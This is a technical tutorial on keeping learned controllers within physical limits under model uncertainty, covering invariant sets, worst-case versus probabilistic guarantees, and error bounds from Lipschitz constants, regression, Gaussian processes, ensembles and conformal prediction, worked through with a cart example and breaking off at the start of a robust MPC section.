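# Enforcing constraints on learned agents with uncertainty intervals

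## What constraint enforcement means when the model is uncertain

Constraint enforcement means keeping a system within fixed limits while it works, such as a car in its lane, a motor below its maximum torque, or a room within a temperature range. This is harder when a learned agent, a controller trained on data, chooses the actions. The standard example is a reinforcement-learning policy, a function from situations to actions tuned by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This training does not guarantee that the agent will stay within the limits. One remedy is to pair the agent with a model that predicts where each action leads. Because no model of a physical system is exact, the model predicts an interval of outcomes (in several dimensions, a set), and the controller allows only actions whose predicted outcomes all stay within the limits.

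### The agent, the model and the limit

At each time step the agent observes a state x, a few numbers such as position and speed that describe the machine and its surroundings well enough to predict what comes next. It then chooses an action u. The next state is x' = f(x, u, w), where f is the model and w is the disturbance, which covers everything that makes the real next state differ from the predicted one. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) includes wind, motor wear and modelling error in the disturbance. Constraints can apply to states or to actions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the lane of a self-driving car as an example of a state constraint and the range of an actuator as an example of an action constraint.

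The designer makes an assumption only when choosing the uncertainty set, the set of values they suppose w can take. Including w in the equation adds no assumption because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, any recorded history of a machine fits such an equation for some sequence of disturbances, even if the model is so poor that w accounts for all of the machine's behavior. In one dimension, the uncertainty set is an interval. Its coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. With a good model, a small set can have high coverage.

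A cart on a short straight track is simple enough to check by hand. Let x be its distance from the middle of the track in metres and u the move it attempts in one step. Then

x' = x + u + w.

The track ends one metre from the middle on either side, so the state limit is |x| ≤ 1. The motor can shift the cart by at most 0.3 per step, so |u| ≤ 0.3. The designer assumes |w| ≤ 0.1. From x = 0.5 with u = 0.2, the model predicts 0.7, so the interval for the real next state is 0.6 to 0.8.

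### Randomness and ignorance in one disturbance

Part of w is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the system that more data would reduce. If the cart's wheels slip by a different amount at every step, the slip is aleatoric. If an engineer entered the wrong wheel diameter, so that every move comes out a few per cent too long, the error is epistemic, and measuring the wheel would remove it.

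The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) observes that describing the data with more variables tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data to fit. A cart with a sensor for the floor surface could predict some of its slip, but it would first have to learn how slip depends on the surface.

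Whether more data reduces uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions, in which a hidden bit decides the outcome in one region and has no effect in the other. No amount of data from the region where the bit has no effect reduces the uncertainty about the other, but a single observation from the other region removes it. Likewise, a thousand runs on the left half of the track reveal nothing about a sticky patch on the right half.

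Many methods nevertheless fold randomness and ignorance into one disturbance with one bound. *A Simple Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2021) shows the arithmetic for model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan a finite sequence of actions, applies the first and plans again at the next step. Take a linear model x' = Ax + Bu + w whose matrices A and B are off by unknown amounts ΔA and ΔB. The lumped disturbance is ΔA·x + ΔB·u + w, and its bound is the sum of the three terms' largest possible sizes. Suppose the cart's real moves differ from the attempted ones by up to 10% and slip adds at most 0.07. The largest attempted move is 0.3, so the lumped bound is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.1, the figure assumed above.

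A single constant bound lets a planner work out its safety margins in advance, so planning takes no more computation than it would with an exact model. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) describes a constant bound as the simplest and most common treatment of uncertainty in MPC, but notes that it can be very conservative. For example, when the cart makes a small move of u = −0.1, the 10% error contributes only 0.01, so the true disturbance cannot exceed 0.08, but the controller still leaves room for 0.1.

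Lumping also ignores that some errors persist. The model in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) has an unknown parameter that stays constant and a separate disturbance that is independent from one step to the next. A controller built on such a model can use past moves to narrow down the parameter, but a lumped bound treats the same error as if it could change sign at every step. Lumping loses less information when the controller can measure a varying parameter as it runs, as in *Deadbeat Robust Model Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025), because the extra term then enters only the predictions for later steps.

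*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) treats aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Its method propagates only aleatoric uncertainty through its predictions. To account for epistemic uncertainty, it computes the share of the predicted variance that is aleatoric. A share near 1 indicates little epistemic uncertainty in that region, and the method marks only states and actions whose share exceeds a threshold as sufficiently certain.

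### Why meeting the limit now is not enough

Suppose a car is half a metre from the edge of its lane and drifting towards it at 2 metres per second. If the tyres can slow the sideways motion by at most 3 metres per second every second, stopping the drift takes 2² / (2 × 3), or about 0.67 metres. The car is still inside its lane, but it will leave whatever the driver does. At 1 metre per second, it would need only 0.17 metres to stop and could stay in the lane. According to *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, a steering angle that fails to match the curve for a fraction of a second can put a car that is still on the road into a state where it cannot avoid leaving the road.

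A controller that checks only the present state will therefore accept some states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. It needs an invariant set, a set of states in which the system can be kept forever. A set qualifies if, from every state in it, some permitted action leads to a state in the set. Checking one step ahead is enough because the same condition holds at the next state. For the car, the pairs of position and speed whose stopping distance fits inside the lane form such a set.

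The test is stricter when there is a disturbance. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses a definition that goes back to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. For systems like the cart, a set S is robustly invariant if for every x in S there is a permitted action u such that x + u + w lies in S for every disturbance w in the uncertainty set. The controller observes x but not w before it acts, so a single action has to work for every possible disturbance.

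The whole track, |x| ≤ 1, passes. Where |x| ≤ 0.9, the cart can stay put, and where |x| is between 0.9 and 1, a push of at most 0.1 towards the middle is enough. At x = 1, for example, the action u = −0.1 aims for 0.9, and the real next state falls between 0.8 and 1.0. The cart is easier to constrain than the car because it carries no speed from one step to the next, so there is no position on the track from which it can't avoid leaving.

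If the disturbance is large enough, no robustly invariant set can exist, and Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for disturbance sizes at which this happens. For the cart, no part of the track, however small, is robustly invariant once the disturbance can exceed 0.3. This is because the action at the rightmost state of any candidate set has to push back by at least as much as the disturbance can push out, and the motor can push by at most 0.3.

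It is usually harder to find an invariant set large enough for the machine to do its work than to find one at all. A robot that never moves will not hit stationary objects, as Hsu and colleagues note, and early self-driving prototypes sometimes took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge.

### What a guarantee permits

A worst-case guarantee covers every disturbance in the uncertainty set. If |w| never exceeds 0.1, the cart never leaves the track, over any length of time and in any order of disturbances. The guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each value is, so a value that occurs once a century requires as much caution as one that occurs every minute. It doesn't cover even a single step with w = 0.15. Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that such guarantees chase "absolute safety" by tying each one to an operational design domain, the stated conditions under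 which it applies, which here include the interval for w.

A probability guarantee allows rare violations. Engineers write it as a chance constraint, a limit that must hold with at least a stated probability. The first thing to check is whether that probability applies to one step or to a whole run. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove a link between the two in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*. If, from any state inside the limit, the next state is also inside with probability at least 1 − δ, then a system that starts inside stays there for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. At ten steps a second, a 99% guarantee per step (δ = 0.01) becomes a guarantee of about 37% over 100 steps, or ten seconds. Guaranteeing 99% over all 100 steps this way requires a δ of about 0.0001. These probabilities are lower bounds, and a machine that spends most of its time far from its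 limits will do better.

The guarantee can also cover only a finite number of steps if the noise has no upper bound, as with a normal distribution. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that a large enough draw will eventually force the system out of the safe set in one step. For the cart, any w above 2.3 does this from every position, whatever the action. With realistic noise, this could take many times the life of the machine.

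A guarantee about the average is weaker still. In reinforcement learning it usually takes the form of a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step may incur a cost for unsafe behaviour and the expected total cost per run must stay within a budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten averages 10 per run. It therefore satisfies the constraint, even though one run in ten incurs four times the budget.

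In their measurements on simulated navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs incurred 4.4 to 18.2 times the budgeted cost. Most of these results are weak evidence against average guarantees, because in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task the policies also exceeded the budget on average. The ninth is stronger evidence, because an algorithm called constrained policy optimization kept its average cost to 19, within the budget, while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also achieved little of the task.

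A guarantee about average cost can be worded so that it sounds stronger than it is. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but it limits only expected cost, so the cost of a single run may exceed the limit.

A guarantee on the average number of violations can imply a guarantee on their probability, but the converse fails. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the fact that the probability of any violation during a run is at most the expected number of steps in violation. If that expected number is at most 0.01, at least 99% of runs have no violations. But if 1% of runs spend 50 steps in violation and the rest spend none, 99% of runs have no violations and the expected number is still 0.5, fifty times the 0.01 limit. *Towards Probabilistically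 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a well-chosen cost can imply a probability constraint without being equivalent to it.

A constraint can also be averaged over time. *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (Shi and Jones, 2025) cites a European building standard that allows conditions to be outside the comfort limits 5% of the time. Over a year that is 438 hours, which could all come in a row as eighteen cold days in January. Shi and Jones distinguish a bound that the average must meet only in the long run from a stricter one that the running average must meet at every moment from the start. The stricter bound rules out the eighteen cold days in January but would still allow them at the end of December.

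Occasional violations are tolerable for heating. Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, name building climate and wind turbine loads as cases where it is enough to stay within the limit for a prescribed share of the time. In both, harm accumulates gradually and a single excursion matters little, unlike a single collision. Hsu and colleagues accept probability guarantees for a robot vacuum cleaner but doubt them for cars, where the most important events are rare and their probability can easily fall below the designer's threshold.

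### Limits inside the planner or around the agent

A system can enforce the limit while planning an action or after an agent has proposed one. In constrained planning, the component that chooses the action is given the limit and the uncertainty set, and searches only among plans that respect them. MPC is the main example. The other approach puts a runtime layer around an agent that someone else may have trained for the task alone. The agent proposes an action, and the layer either lets it through or replaces it. Safety filters and shields both work this way. A safety filter changes an uncertified action as little as possible, while a shield, computed from a finite model, restricts which actions the agent may choose. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between planning and runtime enforcement. The invariant set appears in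 both approaches, as a constraint on the plan in the first and as a test of the proposed action in the second.

Designers can also build limits into training, as constrained reinforcement learning does with budgets. These limits shape what the agent tends to do, but they don't block a particular bad action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this gap with a runtime layer that converts the remaining budget into a limit on each action.

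A runtime layer is appealing in practice because it does not depend on the agent. Wabersich and colleagues describe filters around hand-designed controllers, learned ones and human operators, and an engineer can retrain the agent without redoing the safety argument. However, an agent trained without the filter may perform worse, because it can keep proposing actions that the filter has to change and making plans that rely on those actions. Hsu and colleagues show that this loss is avoidable in principle. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest safe set, and with such a filter the best achievable performance equals that of the best constrained controller. This result assumes that the designer optimises the agent with the filter in place.

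## Estimating bounds on model error from data and prior knowledge

Planners and runtime layers both rely on an uncertainty set, and their guarantees fail if the set is too small. Engineers obtain the set from physical limits, regression, Gaussian processes, ensembles of neural networks or conformal prediction. These methods differ mainly in the assumptions they add to the data, which alone cannot rule out a large error at an unvisited state.

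All the data-driven methods can use the same records. For each recorded step, subtract the next state that the model predicted from the one that occurred. If z = (x, u) stands for the state and action together, the difference is

y = g(z) + ε.

Here g is the repeatable part of the error, such as the effect of a slope in the cart's track, and ε is the random part, such as wheel slip. A bound on the next disturbance w has to cover both. (Finite models need intervals on transition probabilities instead, which belong with shields.)

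### Physical limits and Lipschitz constants

The simplest bound needs no data. If a manufacturer guarantees the diameter of the cart's wheels to within 2%, a move of at most 0.3 metres is off by at most 0.006 metres. The bound is valid as long as the wheels are within that tolerance.

Measurements can tighten such a bound if g cannot change abruptly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its value by at most L·d. Suppose that g has a known constant L and that the noise ε never exceeds E in size. A measurement y₁ at the point z₁ then limits g at every other point z:

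y₁ − E − L·d ≤ g(z) ≤ y₁ + E + L·d,

where d is the distance from z₁ to z. The lower half takes two steps to prove. Since the noise added at most E to the measurement, g(z₁) is at least y₁ − E, and between z₁ and z the function can fall by at most L·d. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use this half in an algorithm for tasks such as controller tuning, which they test in numerical experiments. The algorithm tries a new setting only if the lower bound on its performance stays above a safety threshold.

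Each measurement gives an interval, and the true value lies in all of them. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) therefore takes the largest of the lower bounds and the smallest of the upper bounds. For the cart, let L be 0.1 per metre and E be 0.01. A measured error of 0.03 at position 0.2 puts g(0.5) between −0.01 and 0.07. A measured error of 0.05 at position 0.6 puts it between 0.03 and 0.07, which lies within the first interval and so gives the combined bounds. With new slip of up to 0.01, the next disturbance at position 0.5 lies between 0.02 and 0.08. A controller that corrects for the midpoint of 0.05 needs a margin of only 0.03, compared with 0.1 under the blanket assumption |w| ≤ 0.1.

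The same calculation also tests L and E. If two intervals for the same point do not overlap, L or E is too small. Overlap does not prove that both are large enough, since the function may still jump where there are no data.

The computation takes a single pass over the data, but the number of measurements needed becomes a problem in high dimensions. On the two-metre track, twenty measurements spaced 0.1 metres apart put every point within 0.05 metres of a measurement. The same spacing over the same range in six dimensions requires 20⁶, or 64 million, measurements.

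Obtaining L is harder. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known constant, which need not be tight, and justifies the assumption by citing the many methods that estimate one from data. Fiedler and colleagues reject those methods for hard safety limits because the measurements used in the estimate would already have to be safe. This objection is weaker for a machine with years of logged operation. Even with such logs, however, the steepest slope between any two recorded noise-free points cannot exceed the true L and may be below it. An estimate from data therefore needs a safety factor, and the data do not determine how large it should be.

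Local estimates have a similar weakness. At every step, *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) slightly perturbs each component of the state and measures how much the computed next state changes. This gives the slope at the current state, which may be smaller than the slope a short distance away.

If the model is a neural network, an engineer can limit the network's Lipschitz constant. Schoellig and colleagues describe a bound on this constant for networks with common activation functions, which is the product of the largest stretching factors of the layers' weight matrices. They also describe training methods that keep those factors small. But the error is the difference between the real system and the network, so its constant can be as large as the sum of their two constants, and the engineer still needs another way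 to bound the real system's constant.

### Linear regression and parameter error

A Lipschitz bound uses each measurement only in its neighbourhood. If the system has the form x' = Ax + Bu + w with unknown matrices A and B, every measurement bears on the same few numbers, and far fewer are enough. Least squares picks the estimates Â and B̂ that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. The solution is

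[Â B̂] = X⁺Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of M are the recorded states and actions and the columns of X⁺ are the states that followed. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of samples. The inverse exists only if the recorded states and actions vary in every direction.

Schoellig and colleagues give two forms for the remaining errors ΔA = A − Â and ΔB = B − B̂. A norm bound limits the size of each matrix separately: ‖ΔA‖ ≤ e_A and ‖ΔB‖ ≤ e_B. An ellipsoidal bound limits them jointly. It requires that

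trace([ΔA ΔB] Q [ΔA ΔB]ᵀ) ≤ c

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the matrix Q gives more weight to directions that the data cover well. If the data fix the sum of two parameters but say little about each one alone, the ellipsoid is long and thin. A norm bound has to allow the full length in every direction.

Either form gives the lumped disturbance ΔA·x + ΔB·u + w from the previous section. Its uncertainty set must contain every value this sum can take for permitted states and actions, possible noise, and parameter errors within the bound.

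For the cart, suppose that x' = x + bu + w, with b close to 1 but unknown. An engineer records 100 moves of 0.3 metres. The slip w is independent from move to move, averages zero, has a standard deviation of 0.035 and never exceeds 0.07. The standard error of the estimate of b is 0.035 / (0.3 × √100), or about 0.012, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.023. For the largest move, this uncertainty adds 0.007 to the slip bound, for a total of 0.077, compared with 0.1 from the 10% tolerance in the previous section. If the engineer had recorded only moves of 0.03 metres, the interval would be ten times as wide and the total bound would be 0.139, which is larger than the bound from the tolerance.

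The 95% is the probability, over possible data sets, that the interval contains the true b. If the interval misses b, it misses it at every step. The engineer therefore accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee does not hold from the start, rather than a guarantee that fails on 5% of the steps.

The estimate and its interval also depend on the linear form being right. Regression extends to nonlinear systems if the engineer chooses a list of basis functions, such as squares or sines of the state, and fits their coefficients by the same formula. With the wrong list, the estimate can be biased and the interval far too narrow, as Schoellig and colleagues show for a car on hilly terrain. They also note that even with the correct structure, some linear systems require an exponential amount of data in the worst case.

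### Gaussian processes

When the form of g is unknown, engineers often turn to a Gaussian process, which assumes only that errors at nearby points are similar. A formula called the kernel specifies how similar. The usual choice is

κ(z, z') = s² exp(−‖z − z'‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where s is the typical size of g and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which it changes noticeably. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, explain the reasoning. The method treats g as a random function. Before any measurements, g(z) has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s at every point, and its values at two points have covariance κ. After N measurements with normal noise of variance σₙ², the distribution is still normal, and its mean and variance are

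μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = κ(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(z).

The vector y contains the measurements, K contains the kernel values between each pair of measured points, and k(z) contains the kernel values between z and each measured point.

With s = 0.05, ℓ = 0.3 metres, σₙ = 0.01 and a single measurement of 0.04, the mean at the measured position is 0.038 and the standard deviation is 0.010. At 0.3 metres away, the mean drops to 0.023 and the standard deviation rises to 0.040. Far from the measurement, they return to 0 and 0.05.

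The formula for the variance does not include the measured values y, so a surprising measurement shifts the mean but does not widen the band unless the engineer refits s, ℓ and σₙ. Engineers usually fit these by maximising the probability of the recorded data, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can end in a poor local optimum that depends on its starting point. Computing time is also a limit, since it grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

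The uncertainty set is the band μ(z) ± βσ(z), plus an allowance for fresh noise. With β = 2 it contains g(z) with a probability of about 95%, at one chosen point and on the assumption that g really is a random draw from the assumed distribution. A controller needs more than that. It visits many states, so the band has to hold at all of them at once, and also after each update with new data. The machine's g is a fixed function and not a random draw, and the noise may not be normal. Fiedler and colleagues derive a β that meets these demands from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

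β = B + (R/σₙ) √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

With this β, the band contains g everywhere and at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Large noise values must be about as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The determinant grows as measurements accumulate. B is an upper bound on the norm of g in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates.

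### The RKHS norm in plain words

The RKHS norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes it as a measure of complexity. The kernel defines a set of basic patterns, from slow waves to fast ones, and each function is a weighted sum of them. The squared norm is the sum of the squared weights, each divided by a number specific to its pattern. That number is tiny for fast patterns, so even a little rapid variation makes the norm large.

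In the cart example, suppose the error swings from +0.05 to −0.05 over one length scale, 0.3 metres. Any function that does this has a norm of at least 2.25. If the same swing takes place within 0.03 metres, the norm is at least 20. The norm also limits the size of the error, because |g(z)| cannot exceed s times the norm. If we choose B = 2, we therefore assume that the cart's error stays below 0.1 everywhere and makes neither of these swings.

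With B = 2, R = σₙ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and one measurement, β is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, nearly three times the customary value of 2. According to Fiedler and colleagues, all the implementations they know of in their field replace the formula with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, and so lose the guarantee.

Part of the band's width is avoidable. Far from the measurement, the band is 5.5 × 0.05, or about ±0.28, although B = 2 implies that g stays within ±0.1. The formula adds width for noise even where no noisy data influence the estimate. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into two terms. One is B times the uncertainty from unexplored regions, and the other accounts for the effect of measurement noise on the estimate. For the cart, this bound would be about 0.1 plus a small correction far from the data. The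 paper also derives versions for noise that has heavier tails or is correlated between measurements. If only the variance of the noise is known, a bound still exists, but it can be too wide to use.

They tested the bounds on a controller for a one-dimensional system with partly unknown dynamics. They measured the share of 1,000 states from which the controller could find an action that satisfied the safety constraint across the whole band. The thesis bound did worst. An older bound by Fiedler and others beat the new one by at most 1.1% when data were scarce, and fell behind as data accumulated. A tighter bound therefore lets the controller find a safe action from more states without any new assumption about the system.

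None of this removes the need for B. Fiedler and colleagues accept that g usually lies in some suitable function space, but they consider a numerical bound on its norm a severe assumption and know of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. Choosing a huge B to be safe doesn't help, since the band may become too wide to certify anything new. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) speeds up the method with a finite set of waves and adds a term for the approximation error, but its bound still requires B.

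Estimating B from the data normally fails because, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains, finite data give only a lower bound on the true function's norm. We can compute the smallest norm among all functions that pass through the measured points, but the true function also passes through those points, so its norm is at least as large. The paper proposes measuring on denser and denser grids, observing how quickly the computed norm levels off, and extrapolating to the value it approaches. It proves the rate of convergence for a family of common kernels.

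The method requires noise-free measurements at points the engineer chooses. This is realistic when the function is a computer program, such as an MPC controller that a neural network will imitate. Measurements of a robot's model error are noisy and come from whatever states the robot happens to reach, so the problem remains open for that case. The method also excludes the squared-exponential kernel used above, which is one of the most popular kernels.

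One solution is to use the Gaussian process to guide the search for good settings and the Lipschitz bound to ensure safety. Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm does this, so an engineer can tune β without compromising safety. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) instead obtains a Lipschitz constant from the Gaussian process. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so it has its own uncertainty band, and the largest slope in that band bounds how fast the error can change. This constant inherits the assumptions behind the band, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

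### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so engineers usually replace them with neural networks. A single network does not measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to a lack of data, so engineers train several networks, typically from different random starting points, and compare their predictions. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state. The predictions should agree where there are data and differ elsewhere, so the disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

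If network k predicts mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, the variance of the combined prediction is

(average of the σₖ²) + (variance of the μₖ).

The average of the networks' predicted variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. Suppose three networks each predict the cart's error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Near the data, their means are 0.028, 0.030 and 0.032, which have a standard deviation of less than 0.002. On an unvisited stretch, their means are −0.04, 0.01 and 0.06, which have a standard deviation of 0.041, so the epistemic part is larger than the aleatoric part.

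*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) criticises the common practice of using the plain variance across the ensemble's predictions, because that variance mixes the two parts. The paper instead uses a divergence equal to the entropy (a measure of spread) of the mixture of the individual predictions, minus the average entropy of those predictions. This divergence is zero when all the networks predict the same distribution, however wide.

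A divergence is a score, not yet an uncertainty set, so the engineer has to choose a threshold. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) sets the threshold by applying the conformal method described below to the scores of familiar inputs, and discards any prediction that scores higher. This controls how often the system mistakenly discards predictions for familiar inputs, but not how often it accepts predictions for unfamiliar ones.

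An ensemble can fail to flag an unfamiliar input when its networks agree on a wrong prediction. The networks share their training data and usually their architecture, so they can make the same mistake. Methods that compute bounds from ensembles have to assume that this does not happen. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* assumes that, within its region of sufficient certainty, the ensemble is a consistent and unbiased estimator and more data always improve it. The first assumption can follow from careful initialisation and the second usually holds for large enough networks, but neither is guaranteed for a particular trained ensemble. An ensemble also takes more computation than one network, since training and prediction both multiply by the number of members.

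### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the form of g, the quality of the model or the distribution of the noise. It takes any trained model and measures its errors on N new cases, the calibration set, which played no part in training. To reach a coverage of 1 − α, it sorts these errors by size and takes the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If q is the size of that error, the interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe this split version, so called because it separates training data from calibration data, as the most widely used.

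If the new case is exchangeable with the N calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. Leaving ties aside, the probability that it ranks no higher than place k is k/(N + 1), and the formula gives the smallest k for which this is at least 1 − α.

For a coverage of 95%, α is 0.05. With N = 99, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest error. With N = 19, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q is the largest error in the set. With N = 10, the position is 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11. The set has only ten errors, so the method gives no finite bound. The largest of ten errors supports a coverage of at most 10/11, about 91%.

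The coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual coverage with a particular set may be higher or lower. With continuous errors, the actual coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for N = 99 and about 0.7 for N = 999.

The 95% guarantee also averages over states, which matters more for safety. Suppose the cart spends 90% of its time on dry floor, where the interval contains 99% of outcomes, and 10% on wet floor, where it contains 59%. The average is still 95%, but the interval misses 41% of outcomes on wet floor. If the edge of the track is wet, the interval fails most often there, where its accuracy is most important.

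*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) criticizes earlier robotics methods for calibrating without regard to state or action, and uses camera images to adjust the calibration to the surroundings. A simpler method is to divide each error by the standard deviation that a Gaussian process or an ensemble predicts, then calibrate the ratio. This makes the interval wider where the predicted deviation is larger. Calibration restores average coverage even if the predicted deviations are all too small, so it corrects the main weakness of ensembles, but it does not guarantee coverage at each state.

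The method's only assumption is exchangeability, which may not hold in control. Retraining an agent or correcting its actions with a safety filter changes the states it visits, so old errors may no longer represent new ones. Adaptive and robust variants of the method address such changes.

### Covering a whole trajectory

A planner looks many steps ahead, and the error after fifty steps can be much larger than the one-step bound. One way to bound it is to propagate the one-step interval through the model. If the system can stretch differences by a factor of up to 1.2 per step, errors of up to 0.01 at each step can add up to 0.26 after ten steps. This method is valid if the one-step bound holds everywhere, as a Lipschitz or Gaussian-process bound does under its assumptions. With conformal intervals, or any other per-step probability guarantee, the chance of a miss also accumulates from step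 to step.

The alternative is to calibrate on complete trajectories, which are exchangeable if they start from independently drawn states under the same policy. Consecutive steps within a trajectory are not exchangeable, because an error at one step affects the next. The model predicts every state of a trajectory from its starting state, and comparing these predictions with the recorded states gives the error after one step, two steps and so on. The measured errors therefore already include any growth over time.

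The union bound turns per-step coverage into coverage for the whole run. The probability that at least one of T intervals fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, even if the failures are dependent. For 90% coverage over 50 steps, setting α = 0.1/50 = 0.002 at each step is enough. This requires at least 499 calibration runs. With 1,000 runs, the bound at each step is the second-largest error observed at that step.

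The other route gives each run a single score, its largest error. Ordinary split conformal prediction on these scores yields one number q that bounds the errors at all steps together, with no division of α. Since errors tend to be larger late in the run, a bound of equal size for all steps would be too loose early on. A method by Cleaveland and others, which Ma and colleagues adopt, multiplies the error eₜ at step t by a weight wₜ before taking the maximum:

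score = max(w₁e₁, …, w_T e_T).

The bound at step t is then q/wₜ. The method chooses weights with a fixed sum that minimize q, using data that it doesn't reuse for calibration.

Ma and colleagues use these bounds to check learned policies for tasks such as balancing a pole, following a lane and flying a drone. They learn a model of the system, use it to predict each later state from the starting state, and surround each prediction with its conformal bound. The policy passes from that starting state if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. They set α = 0.1, collected 1,000 calibration runs and used 100 of them to fit the weights. The bound is therefore the 811th smallest of the remaining 900 scores. They repeated the check on 2,000 new runs to estimate how often the policy passes.

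On the pole-balancing task, none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the paper's own policy kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50. Two competitors matched it on the drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. The maximum score gave the same result as the union bound in most cases and a worse one on one drone task. The paper attributes this lack of improvement to the trained systems' errors, which hardly changed over time, so the weights could make little difference.

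The final guarantee is the product of three factors: the share of starting states that passed minus a margin for sampling error, 1 − α, and 1 − δ, where δ = 0.05. For 2,000 runs the margin is 0.03, so with α = 0.1, even a policy that passes every time gets a guarantee of at most 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%.

Multiplying the probabilities of success assumes that the coverage of 1 − α holds from every fixed starting state, but split conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. Adding up the probabilities of failure instead requires only average coverage, and it lowers the combined value of the first two factors only from 0.873 to 0.870.

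| Method | Assumption that makes the set valid | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | The stated tolerance is true | Worst case |
| Lipschitz bound | Known upper bounds on the constant L and the noise E | Worst case, for all states and actions |
| Linear regression | Correct linear form or basis functions; noise of a known type | Holds for all states and actions with probability 1 − δ over the data |
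| Gaussian process with a valid β | The error function suits the kernel; known norm bound B; noise of a known type | Holds for all states and actions at once with probability 1 − δ over the noise in the data |
| Ensemble of neural networks | Networks are unbiased and disagree wherever they are wrong | None without further assumptions or calibration |
| Split conformal prediction, one step | New case exchangeable with the calibration cases | Coverage of 1 − α, on average over states and calibration sets |
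| Split conformal prediction, whole run | New run exchangeable with the calibration runs, including the same policy | Coverage of 1 − α for all steps together, on average over starting states and calibration sets |

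## Robust model predictive control for worst-case errors

A controller that has an uncertainty set for the disturbance can take it into account while planning. Robust model predictive control (robust MPC) looks N steps ahead and accepts a plan only if the system would stay within its limits for every sequence of disturbances in the set. The learned part is usually the model and its error bound. At each step the planner solves this problem:

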